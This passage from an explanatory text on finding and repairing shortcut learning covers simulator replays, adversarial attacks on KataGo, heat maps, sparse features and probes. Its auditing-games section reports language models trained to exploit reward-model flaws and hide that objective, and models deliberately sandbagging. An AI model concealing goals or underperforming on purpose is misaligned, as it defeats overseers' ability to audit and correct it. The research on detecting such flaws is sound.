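| Rate of loss in the replay | 5% | 1% |

The replay reverses the network's ranking and shows that its scores are far too low in both places. It also tests the rival explanation that a published procedure makes the crossings safe. If the procedure required one stream of traffic to cross 2,000 feet above the other, the simulated aircraft would do so too. The replay would then give about 50 losses at the busy crossings (the 0.5% assumed earlier for that case), confirming that they were safer than other places. A result of 500 rules out this explanation, provided that the simulator includes the procedure. If engineers deleted the height limits along with the controllers'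 instructions, they would create conflicts that the procedure prevents in reality.

Other simulator errors matter less if they affect all places alike. Suppose the simulator wrongly reports a loss for 1% of the pairs that would have stayed separated. The rates become about 6% at busy crossings and 2% elsewhere, so the busy crossings still look three times as dangerous. An error confined to the busy crossings is more serious because it could produce the whole difference. The simulator might make aircraft climb too slowly on the routes that meet there.

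To look for such errors, engineers can first replay the traffic with the instructions included and compare the simulated paths with the recorded ones. Carvell and colleagues made a similar check on their simulator of British airspace, using 46 recorded training exercises. The average error for each set of exercises was between 0.17 and 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and between 10 and 37 feet vertically. In every set, fewer than 8% of aircraft exceeded the instructors' suggested limits of 2.5 miles and 500 feet, and the researchers checked those aircraft by hand. The recorded paths came from the training college's own simulator, so the check shows that the two simulators agree but not that either matches real aircraft.

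The replay may match poorly without the instructions even if it matches well with them. Pilots would probably ask the controller if they heard nothing as another aircraft approached, but the replay leaves that out. The 5% is therefore an estimate of what would happen if nobody did anything.

### Searching for failures automatically

A program can also look for the cases that make a system fail. It needs a way to generate cases, access to the system's answers, and a rule for recognising failure. The program tries many cases, keeps those that come closest to making the system fail, and varies them further.

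Go is well suited to this because a lost game is a clear failure. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's response to any position but had no access to its parameters. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker won 97.3% of games against a version of KataGo that used 4,096 steps of search for each move, enough to play better than any human. Yet amateurs easily beat the attacker, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out.

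In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The attacker lets KataGo surround one of its groups, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't detect the danger. The attack worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million steps per move. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several top programs.

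Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the weakness comes from training. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and may have picked up a way of judging whether a group is safe that works for ordinary shapes but not for rings. If so, the rule is a shortcut in the strict sense, because it would pass any test made up of KataGo's usual games. They also trained a program with a different type of neural network and found the same weakness, which ruled out KataGo's network type as the explanation.

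They also tested whether further training could remove it. KataGo's developers had already added ring positions to its training at the end of 2022, and later versions reliably beat the original attacker. The researchers then trained new attackers:

| Defence | Result against a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training, December 2023 version | Lost 65% of games at 4,096 steps of search |
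| Ring positions added to training, May 2024 version | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 steps |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Lost 81% of games at 512 steps |

All three attackers used new kinds of ring. People see little difference between the rings and can defend against all of them, but the retrained programs had apparently learned to recognise particular examples. The attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defence. Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It tricked KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where the rules then prevented KataGo from recapturing, and won 91% of games at 512 steps.

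The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same research group, reports that the attacker with the 65% win rate won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 16 times as much.

It is unclear how vulnerable the newest Go programs are. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July. He had a two-stone head start and gave no sign of using a ring attack, so the match is little evidence either way about this weakness. A month later, the former champion Ke Jie claimed on a livestream that people could beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports the claim but includes no record of the games.

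An air traffic service could search in a similar way, varying the positions, speeds and wind in simulated encounters to find pairs with a low score that lose separation in the replay. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a method called MADRID that searches directly for game situations in which a program does badly, without training an opponent. The crossing error is common enough to find without a search, since 100 random pairs from busy crossings would include about five conflicts. A search is more useful for failures that random sampling would almost never find. But it doesn't show how common those failures are. The attacker's 97% win rate, for example, doesn't mean that KataGo often misjudges rings against ordinary opponents.

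### Examining programs as trainee controllers

Carvell and colleagues let experts decide what counts as a failure. They tested Hawk and Falcon, the two experimental control programs, on the hidden final exercises of the NATS trainee course. The programs' developers could practise only on the course's other exercises.

Each program controlled simulated traffic for three 30-minute sessions. An instructor watched each session, graded the program from "not achieved" to "fully achieved" in several areas, and explained the grades in a written report. A certified assessor then read all the reports and decided whether the program was satisfactory in safety, controlling, planning and coordination. A program had to be satisfactory in all four to pass. The researchers left out radio communication and human factors, which trainees also have to pass.

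Such grades are useful only if instructors broadly agree. To check this, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded sessions, some run by human trainees and some by the programs. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. That is moderate agreement, well above what the researchers got by shuffling the grades at random. The instructors agreed with each other as much about the programs as about the trainees.

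In January 2025, Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four areas, and Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination. The developers revised Hawk in response to the reports, and in August it was satisfactory in every area except safety. The second examination was probably easier to prepare for, because the researchers appear to have used the same three exercises and the developers had read detailed comments on the first.

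The safety grades are the most relevant to shortcuts. Neither program had allowed a loss of separation, so a test that counted losses would have given both a perfect result. The instructors failed both programs because some aircraft would have stayed apart only if nothing unexpected happened. Hawk's report listed six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction. Instructors would also object if a program left a pair at a busy crossing alone because of a low score, even if the two aircraft happened to miss each other.

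Hawk and Falcon did not learn their rules from past traffic, so the examination doesn't show whether this method would catch a learned shortcut. Three half-hour sessions would also contain few rare situations.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Most of these methods, including separate scores and single changes, test only the cues that people have thought of. Wang and colleagues removed known cues from a set of 1,000 medical questions, and accuracy without the pictures fell to 5.2%. They call the set only "shortcut-mitigated" because other cues may remain.

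Input removal lets testers find a shortcut without guessing the cue, but they need to know which evidence the task requires. The method also misses any shortcut hidden in that evidence. If researchers had removed the X-rays from the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals by a metal token, they would have removed the token along with the lungs. The network would have failed, and so appeared to be using the images properly. To find the shortcut, the researchers would have had to cover only the lungs.

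Testing the system in another place can reveal an unsuspected shortcut if the misleading relation is different there, though finding the cause may take further investigation. Instructors can also report faults nobody asked them to look for, but only in situations the exercises include.

The replay would expose the crossing error even if nobody had thought about busy crossings. Engineers could list the pairs with the largest gap between the score and the simulated result, and see where those pairs were. But somebody would first have to realise that the records don't show what happens when controllers leave a conflict alone.

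Automated search depends least on people already suspecting a flaw, as the trick with the two stones shows. It can still test only the situations its simulator can produce and detect only the failures its rule covers. If an air traffic service defined failure as a loss of separation, and its simulated controllers worked as carefully as the real ones, the search would hardly ever count a low score at a busy crossing as a mistake.

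## Finding shortcuts by looking inside the model

Testing a model from the outside reveals a shortcut only if someone finds or makes a case where the shortcut changes the answer. Engineers who can see the model's parameters and internal activity can also take a case the model gets right and examine what it based the answer on.

### How a heat map is made

A heat map divides a model's output among the parts of its input. The two-feature calculation shows the idea on the smallest scale. When the core feature and the shortcut always agreed in training, the model ended up with weights of 0.1 and 0.3, and the features had sizes of 1 and 3. The score for an ordinary positive case is

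0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1

The shortcut supplies 90% of the score, although the answer is correct.

In a neural network, a program has to divide the score one layer at a time, starting from the output. One method is layer-wise relevance propagation. Write *R*ⱼ for the part of the score assigned to unit *j*, and *z*ᵢⱼ for what unit *i* in the layer below contributed to unit *j*. The lower unit then receives

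*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ) *R*ⱼ

If a unit's part of a score of 10 is 6, and two units below it contributed 2 and 1, the program divides the 6 in the same ratio, giving them 4 and 2. It repeats this down to the pixels and colours each one according to its part. The pixels' parts add up to the original score.

Some other heat maps show how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. For the two-feature model, this method would give the weights, 0.1 and 0.3, in every case, so it wouldn't show how much each feature contributed to a particular score.

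Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used relevance propagation to compare two image classifiers, a deep neural network and an older type, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well on held-out photographs, including those of horses. The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's heat maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. People had used the collection for years without noticing the tags.

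The researchers checked the finding by editing photographs. Removing the tag from horse photographs greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

### Sorting thousands of heat maps

Nobody can study a heat map for every picture in a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore built a method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps into groups:

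1. Compute a heat map for every picture of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar each map is to the others, and group similar ones together.
4. Look for a jump in the eigenvalues, numbers that summarise the table of similarities. A large jump means that the maps fall into clearly separate groups.
5. Show a person a few examples from each group.

For the older classifier's horse images, this produced four groups. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other surroundings of the sport in another. They highlighted the source tag in the remaining two, one made up of upright photographs and the other of wide ones.

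SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network, which had looked sound. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software filled in the borders of the others. The filling around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes in the collection. When they changed how the software filled the borders, the network's output changed substantially.

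This is good evidence that sorting can expose a cue nobody suspected. It worked on cues that appeared in many pictures and always in the same place. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method to larger collections. But Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that it worked poorly on complex features and very small groups of exceptions. Those small groups are often the conflicting cases engineers most need to find.

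### When nobody suspects the cue

Engineers more often look at a few explanations than sort through thousands. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this helps someone who doesn't know what to look for. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the pictures in one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other pictures switched the model's answer to that class more than 85% of the time. A sound model had to stay below 10% for every cue.

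When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the heat maps located it fairly well. The researchers compared four kinds of heat map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, and they scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 means identical. But the engineer in their scenario sees X-rays without the tag, and a heat map cannot highlight something that isn't in the picture, so the only possible warning is that the rest of the map looks odd. For three of the four methods, maps from the model that relied on the tag were only weakly similar to maps from the sound model, but an engineer with a single model cannot make that comparison. With the blurred background, the methods were unreliable even when the researchers knew about the cue.

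The heat maps also gave false alarms, often highlighting the tag on tagged pictures even when the model ignored it. On these pictures, their similarity to the ideal map ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. A bright patch is therefore a reason to try cutting and pasting, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, but it doesn't prove by itself that the model uses that part of the picture.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median answers for models that relied on a planted cue.

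| Explanation shown | Not warned about possible cues | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the model's answers | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Effect of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful, but a 3 is a neutral rating, and people who saw influential training pictures also gave sound models a 3. Only people who had been warned and saw the effect of named concepts rejected the bad models. That method measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user chooses, such as "tag", so someone has to think of the concept first.

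By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues. The success with the aeroplanes is also compatible with the negative results, because the sorted maps came from the pictures that contained the blue borders. That is a reason to compute explanations for the whole collection, since a few typical pictures may not contain the cue.

### Shortcuts inherited from a shared model

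Many developers start from a model that someone else has trained on a huge collection of pictures without labels for the developers' task. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists, and the developers train a small classifier on those lists. A shortcut in the shared model can then affect every classifier built on it.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts with a version of relevance propagation that explains why a model treats two pictures as similar. This method divides the similarity among pairs of patches, one from each picture. The paper appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

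One of their tests used a covid-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. The positive X-rays came from one collection, and the negative ones came from that collection and another. The classifier was right 88.6% of the time, but it gave false alarms on 40% of the negative X-rays from the collection that also contained the positive ones, and on none from the other. The 40% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 25 X-rays. The explanations pointed to the cause. PubMedCLIP treated two covid-19 X-rays as similar because both had text printed on them. The researchers could see this without the labels and without knowing which collection an X-ray came from.

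CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and captions from the internet, had a similar problem with text in pictures. It treated two pictures of garbage trucks as alike because of a logo in the corner. When the researchers added the logo to every truck picture in a test, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo on every truck picture was 85.0%, which supports the view that reliance on text had caused the drop.

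They also studied a program that detects faulty products by comparing a picture of each product, pixel by pixel, with pictures of fault-free products. The heat maps mostly highlighted the faults, but part of the score came from fine-grained noise in the background. When the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the pictures, the noise disappeared, the scores fell, and the share of missed faults rose from 4% to 26%.

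Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training method than to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and words printed in a picture help with that regardless of what else it shows.

### Splitting activity into readable features

A heat map shows where a model finds its evidence but not what it finds there. If the map highlights a face, the model might be using the person's age, sex or expression. To find out, researchers examine the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each input. Single numbers in this list rarely have a clear meaning. The usual assumption is that each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the whole list, and that only a few concepts are present at once. The activity *z* is then a sum

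*z* = *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + *x*₃*d*₃ + …

where the *d*'s are the directions and most of the *x*'s are zero. Researchers call this a sparse decomposition, and each direction with its *x* a sparse feature.

Suppose the activity is two numbers, (1.4, 1.4), and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The activity could be 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, or twice the third. A sparse method uses the third, because that takes only one feature. In practice, a program also has to learn the directions from millions of examples. A common tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the activity from a few features at a time. People then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

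In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) used such features to remove a planted shortcut. They trained a classifier to identify people's professions from short biographies in which gender correlated with profession, so the classifier could use either. Their procedure, SHIFT, finds the features that affect the classifier's answers. A person then judges from examples whether each feature is relevant to the task, and the researchers switch off the irrelevant ones. They switched off a feature that responded to words like "she" and "her" in biographies of women, but not one that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), because those words are relevant to profession.

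This procedure is attractive because the judge needs no conflicting cases, such as biographies of male nurses. On the same task, *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) instead ranked features by how much they helped to predict gender on a balanced set, in which gender and profession were unrelated. That avoids human judgement but requires balanced data, which engineers often lack.

A later paper, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), reports that after the removal, its own technique matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT at naming professions, using fewer features and less computing time. The measure of how much gender still affected the results stayed near 50%, the target for a balanced set.

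The task suits the method because the researchers already knew that gender was the shortcut, and words about gender are easy to recognise. The features also never account for all of a model's activity, so the judge would never see a shortcut in the part they leave out. *Decoding Dark Matter* reports that standard autoencoders missed some features that mattered for the biographies, and that more specialised ones recovered part of what was missing.

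### A landing system that looks for the runway

In May 2026, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues at Stanford applied sparse features to aviation in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They note that European guidance calls for checks on a learned system's internal representation of its situation as well as on its inputs and outputs. They propose that, at a minimum, the system should represent task-relevant information separately from the incidental appearance of its images, and should rely mainly on the task-relevant information.

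Their network receives one photograph taken during an approach and marks the four corners of the runway. Other software can then use those corners to calculate the aircraft's position. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide in the original photograph, and errors of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

The network divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 256 squares and describes each with 384 numbers. For each corner of the runway, a small final stage uses these numbers to give every square a weight, then takes the weighted average of the squares' positions. This stage has only about 1,500 parameters, so nearly all the processing must happen earlier, and the 384 numbers are the natural place to look for it.

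The pictures came from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. On test pictures, the median error was 1.9 pixels. The mean was higher, at 4.4 pixels, because a minority of runways were largely hidden or partly outside the frame.

The researchers split the activity into 512 features, with at most eight active in any one square. To separate content from style, they measured how often each feature was active in each of the four sources, then divided the standard deviation of the four rates by their average. Suppose one feature is active in 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% of squares, and another in 18%, 1%, 1% and 0%. Both average 5%, but the ratio is about 0.14 for the first and 1.5 for the second. They labelled the half of the features with the lowest ratios "content" and the other half "style", so half would always count as content, whatever the network had learned.

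The labels look sensible in the examples shown, which the researchers describe as slightly curated. Content features responded to runway markings, the edges of the tarmac and the horizon. Style features responded to textures and to flaws in computer-generated scenery.

To see which features the network relied on, the researchers multiplied each feature's average activity by how strongly the final stage responds to it. Content features received 82% of the total and style features 18%. A second version of the network, which had not first been trained on general photographs, had almost the same split, 80% and 20%, but was much less accurate, with a median error of 3.2 pixels and a mean of 7.4. A high content share therefore doesn't guarantee a good model, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't explain the difference in accuracy.

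The measure also does not show cause and effect. The final stage compares the squares with one another, so a feature that was equally active in all of them would add to the total without moving the estimated corners. A more direct test would be to switch features off and check whether the corners move. Valentin and colleagues leave this to future work.

They also built a detector to run during the approach. It checks which features are active and estimates whether the network has found what it needs. It treats the picture as unusable unless enough features indicate otherwise, and each active feature can only raise its confidence that the picture is usable. Using 34 of the 512 features, it distinguished usable from unusable pictures with an AUC of 0.96. On average, 78% of the chosen features were content features, compared with the 50% expected from a random choice.

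The researchers made the unusable pictures artificially, by cropping the same images they used for the usable ones so that all four runway corners fell outside the frame. The result therefore shows that the detector can detect whether a runway is in view, but not what would happen if fog hid half the runway or if the network mistook a straight road for one.

The detector might also miss a shortcut. If the network relied on a misleading feature that the detector had also selected, that feature would increase the detector's confidence in the wrong answer.

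### Stable features can still be shortcuts

A feature that is equally common in all four sources could still be a shortcut if the sources share the same misleading relation. Valentin and colleagues give the example of clear skies. If it is sunny in all four sources, a feature that depends on sunshine will count as content.

The shared relation might also be a fact about airports. Suppose most of the runways have a taxiway alongside, and the network uses the taxiway to locate the runway's edge. The feature would appear at similar rates in the simulator and the satellite pictures, because both show real airport layouts. The network would make errors at an airfield without a taxiway. Chest tubes on X-rays of collapsed lungs pose the same difficulty.

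A useful feature can also fail the test. If only one of the four sources showed the approach lights, a feature for them would count as style, even though the lights do lead to the runway.

The test is best at catching cues specific to one source, such as a simulator's way of drawing grass. Such cues are common enough to make the test worthwhile, and nobody has to guess the cue beforehand. But like a test at several hospitals, it can only catch cues that differ between the sources. The paper presents separating content from style as necessary for trusting the model, but doesn't claim that it is sufficient.

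### Auditing games

An auditing game tests whether these methods can find a flaw that the people using them did not know about. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account of an interpretability researcher's ideas, describes a version in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher must work out what changed by inspecting the network, without looking at its mistakes. Because the first researcher knows the answer, the players can tell whether the inspection succeeded.

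Recent games use language models. In 2025, Marks and a different group of colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward model that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective when asked. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026). In another game, some models were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. Teams that could only question the models and read their answers failed to identify the sandbagging ones.

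*AuditBench* extends the approach to a collection of models with different hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare tools. Some of the models are trained not to disclose their behaviour when asked directly, because otherwise it would be too easy to find. The crossing network is not trained to hide its shortcut, but the shortcut is still hard to find because researchers cannot question the network at all.

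Finding a flaw also requires identifying what it is. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) points out that a linear probe can be used to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model has a hidden objective, but not to describe the objective. An air traffic service that learned only that its network had a shortcut would not know which scores to distrust.

Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Players in such a game usually know there is a flaw to find, so they search longer than an inspector who has no reason to suspect one. A planted flaw may also be easier to recognise than one that training produced by accident. Including unaltered models in the games would show how often inspectors see flaws that aren't there. The false alarms in the heat map experiments suggest that such mistakes could be a problem.

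### Probes that learn the wrong feature

Some inspectors hope to read directly from a language model's internals whether it represents a statement as true. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probes and prompting methods meant for questions that people can't check. The work came out of training fellowships, one of them at Anthropic, and used two openly available Llama models.

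One of the methods doesn't need to be given the correct answers. It shows the model each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and looks for a direction in the model's activity that gives the two versions opposite and confident values. Truth has this property, since a claim and its denial can't both be true, but other things do too. For example, if a liberal would say "yes" to a political claim, a conservative would usually say "no", so a direction that tracks political leaning can meet both conditions as well as one that tracks truth.

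The researchers found this kind of confusion in practice. On a set of political statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning instead of whether the statement was true. On a set of online comments, they picked up whether the comment was toxic, even when the instructions said to judge something else. In another experiment, the researchers took worked mathematics problems and added features unrelated to whether the solutions were correct, such as flattering agreement with the user, unusual punctuation or a change of tense. Performance fell most when the added feature was most conspicuous.

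The detector had itself taken a shortcut, or something close to one. Lying ranks low among the text features, which gives a reason to expect this. Neither training the probe on easy questions with known answers nor combining several probes reliably prevented the problem. One combination avoided relying on political leaning for the statements but failed on the comments.

The methods were also overconfident where no answer was correct. Given a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, one method learned to label all the liberal opinions as true. Canavan and colleagues admit that this mixture is unrealistic, but they warn more generally that such a probe could fail unnoticed. People would use it where they can't check the answers, so they wouldn't know if it was detecting something other than truth.

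Mallen and Belrose had earlier obtained better results with an alarm for their models that answered correctly for "Alice" and wrongly for "Bob". They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case departed from that pattern. The alarm distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.94, without having seen any of Bob's answers. However, the probes that used no correct answers did worse when trained on a mixture of Alice's and Bob's questions than on Alice's easy ones alone. The models had also learned to switch behaviour at a single name, which is a clearer signal than a real system is likely to provide.

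Inspectors can test a probe as they would any other model, by giving it conflicting cases. For a truth probe, these would include true and false statements from both political sides. To choose these cases, inspectors would again have to think of politics as a possible shortcut.

### Inspecting the crossing network

Inspection could find the crossing error without a replay or a list of suspected cues. If the network uses the entry for busy crossings, relevance propagation would show that this entry repeatedly lowers the score, and sorting the explanations would put the affected pairs in a separate group. A controller who saw the group would probably ask why a busy crossing should make a pair safer.

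If the network recognises crossings from the aircraft's positions, the explanation would be harder to interpret. It would show that the positions affect the score, but any sound model must also use them to work out whether two aircraft will meet. Sparse features could help by separating "near this crossing" from "on converging paths". If the score depended heavily on the first and hardly at all on the second, it could not be a measurement of how close the aircraft will come.

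The judging step that worked for the biographies could fail here. A controller asked whether a busy crossing is relevant to the risk of losing separation would rightly say yes and keep the feature, even though it moves the score in the wrong direction. The content test would also pass it, because busy crossings appear at a steady rate in every year of the records. Inspectors would have to check both whether each feature is relevant and whether it moves the score in the right direction.

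Even then, they might disagree about which way is right, since a protective procedure would also justify a low score. Inspection could provide a clue if the score fell only for pairs already far apart in height, since that would fit a rule separating the streams by level. But if the aircraft change height after the network has given its score, the procedure and the controllers' close watching could leave identical records. Training on those records in the same way would produce the same network, so an inspector could not determine from it which of the two had kept the aircraft apart.

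## Repairing the model and deciding whether to use it

Engineers who find a shortcut usually try to remove it without retraining the model from scratch, because the rest of what it learned may be sound. Every repair needs some information that the original training lacked, most often about which examples contain the misleading cue.

### What each repair must know

The most direct repair is to rebalance the data. In the two-feature calculation, the shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of the examples. If engineers count each conflicting example 19 times, the agreement falls to 50%. The shortcut's first gradient becomes 0.5 × 3 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, while the core feature's stays at 0.5. Engineers need labels for both the cue and the answer, and at least a few conflicting examples.

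If there are none, engineers can make some, for instance by pasting a landbird onto a lake. The edit must not change the bird. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, replaced the backgrounds of bird photographs, then deliberately spoiled 5% of the edits by replacing the bird with one of the other class and keeping the old label. Accuracy on the worst group of pictures fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

Another repair is to train the model to do better on its worst subgroup. The program groups the examples by answer and cue, such as landbirds on water, and gives more weight to whichever group has the largest error. This requires cue labels for all the training and validation examples. A large network may also memorise the few landbirds on water, after which their training error is low and the method has little to correct. Engineers therefore keep the network's weights small and stop training early.

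Retraining only the last layer takes much less computation than retraining the whole network. This works if the earlier layers already compute the core feature and the last layer gives it too little weight. A small balanced set of examples is then enough, preferably ones the network has not seen. Alavi found one case where these conditions held and one where they did not. In a network first trained on general photographs, retraining the last layer on edited bird pictures raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 95.7%. In a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four planted cues, the same repair reached only 19% because the network had never learned to represent the animals properly. Retraining the whole network reached 71%.

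Engineers can also suppress the cue inside the model. They compare the internal activity for pictures with and without the cue, within one class, and take the average difference as the cue's direction, *v*. Further training then minimises

ordinary loss + *λ* (*g* · *v*)²

where *g* describes how the output responds to small changes in the activity, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when a small change along the cue's direction has no effect on the output. A simpler version fixes the activity along that direction at a constant value. Both versions need cue labels for a sample of pictures, and both can damage the core feature if it shares part of the cue's direction.

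### A comparison with very few exceptions

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared these repairs, except simple reweighting, with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). In CFKD, a program alters each picture just enough to change the model's answer, and a teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the model was probably responding to something irrelevant, and CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.

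The five tasks were judging the brightness of a square, recognising smiles in portraits, recognising blond hair in portraits, finding breast cancer in tissue samples, and telling how mature ovarian follicles were. Four tasks came in two versions, which made nine data sets. Eight of these had only 1,000 pictures for training and for validation, which is used to choose between settings. Their rarest combinations of answer and cue had eight training pictures and two validation pictures. The test sets were larger and contained many more of the rare cases.

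The table averages the results over the nine data sets, with correct cue labels for the methods that need them.

| Repair | What it must know | Average accuracy across groups | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 65% | 22% |
| Retraining the last layer | Cue labels for a balanced set | 69% | 36% |
| Training for the worst subgroup | Cue labels for all examples | 71% | 48% |
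| Fixing the activity along the cue's direction | Cue labels for a sample | 75% | 48% |
| Penalising the cue's direction | Cue labels for a sample | 79% | 61% |
| CFKD | A teacher who judges altered pictures correctly | 84% | 63% |

The ranking probably overstates CFKD's advantage. Bender helped to devise it, and the teacher in the experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which none of the other methods received. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it reused pictures from the original training. In most cases the model already classified all 32 correctly, so it had almost nothing to learn from them. On the follicles, with 93 pictures per group, last-layer retraining raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%.

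CFKD also failed once, on one version of the tissue task. Average accuracy stayed at 75.4%, but accuracy on the worst group fell from 42% to 36%. The researchers could not find out why, since judging the altered pictures takes a specialist.

Cue labels are rarely available in practice. Delzer and Bender tried to get them by sorting heat maps, but got usable labels for only five of the nine data sets, mostly by marking out the groups by hand. In one of these, only 20% of the pictures assigned to a rare group belonged there. With such labels, the penalty method left the follicle model less accurate than before the repair (68.8%).

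Choosing the settings was just as difficult. When a rare group has only two validation pictures, a model that guesses will get both right one time in four, so engineers who try dozens of settings will probably find some that pass by luck. The repairs worked best with simple cues, correct labels and enough conflicting examples. Most real repairs are harder than these tests, which all used one type of network, two possible answers and one cue that the researchers already knew about.

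### Repairs that expose another shortcut

Real data often contain several shortcuts. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut could increase its reliance on others.

Alavi explains part of this with a linear model in which each feature adds to the score when it points to the right answer and subtracts when it does not. Suppose a bird's build counts for 2, the background for 4 and a watermark for 3. On a picture where only the watermark misleads, the score is

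before the repair: 2 + 4 − 3 = 3

after removing the background's influence: 2 − 3 = −1

Before the repair, the model got this picture right because the background outweighed the watermark. The watermark's weight hasn't changed, but the background no longer offsets it, so the model now gets the picture wrong. On pictures where both cues mislead, the repair improves the score from −5 to −1, but the model's answer is still wrong. Alavi proves that in this linear model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as the repair covers more cues, though accuracy on other groups can fall.

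Experiments on bird photographs with both cues showed the same pattern. Correcting for the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Correcting for the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% or 85.8% with one correction, depending on the cue, and to 98.2% with both. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments. The cues were planted, so the size of the effect in ordinary data is uncertain.

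A repaired model therefore needs a fresh test, on examples that weren't used to choose the repair. If engineers tested only pictures with misleading backgrounds, they would see the improvement but miss the new errors. Testing every combination of two cues takes four groups of pictures, but ten cues would take 1,024. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that a model can move from a known shortcut to an unknown one, while tests usually cover only the known ones. Engineers should repeat the tests that don't require identifying a cue first, such as trying the model on data from another place.

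### Changing the training target

Some shortcuts persist because of what training rewards. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), language models that could call a search tool learned to use it on mathematics problems whenever the prompt contained a superficial cue. An additional reward for using the tool only when necessary reduced this behavior almost to zero without lowering accuracy. Weakening the link between cue and tool in the training data also worked. The shortcut was strong when at least 80% of the examples followed the cue and largely vanished at 70% or below.

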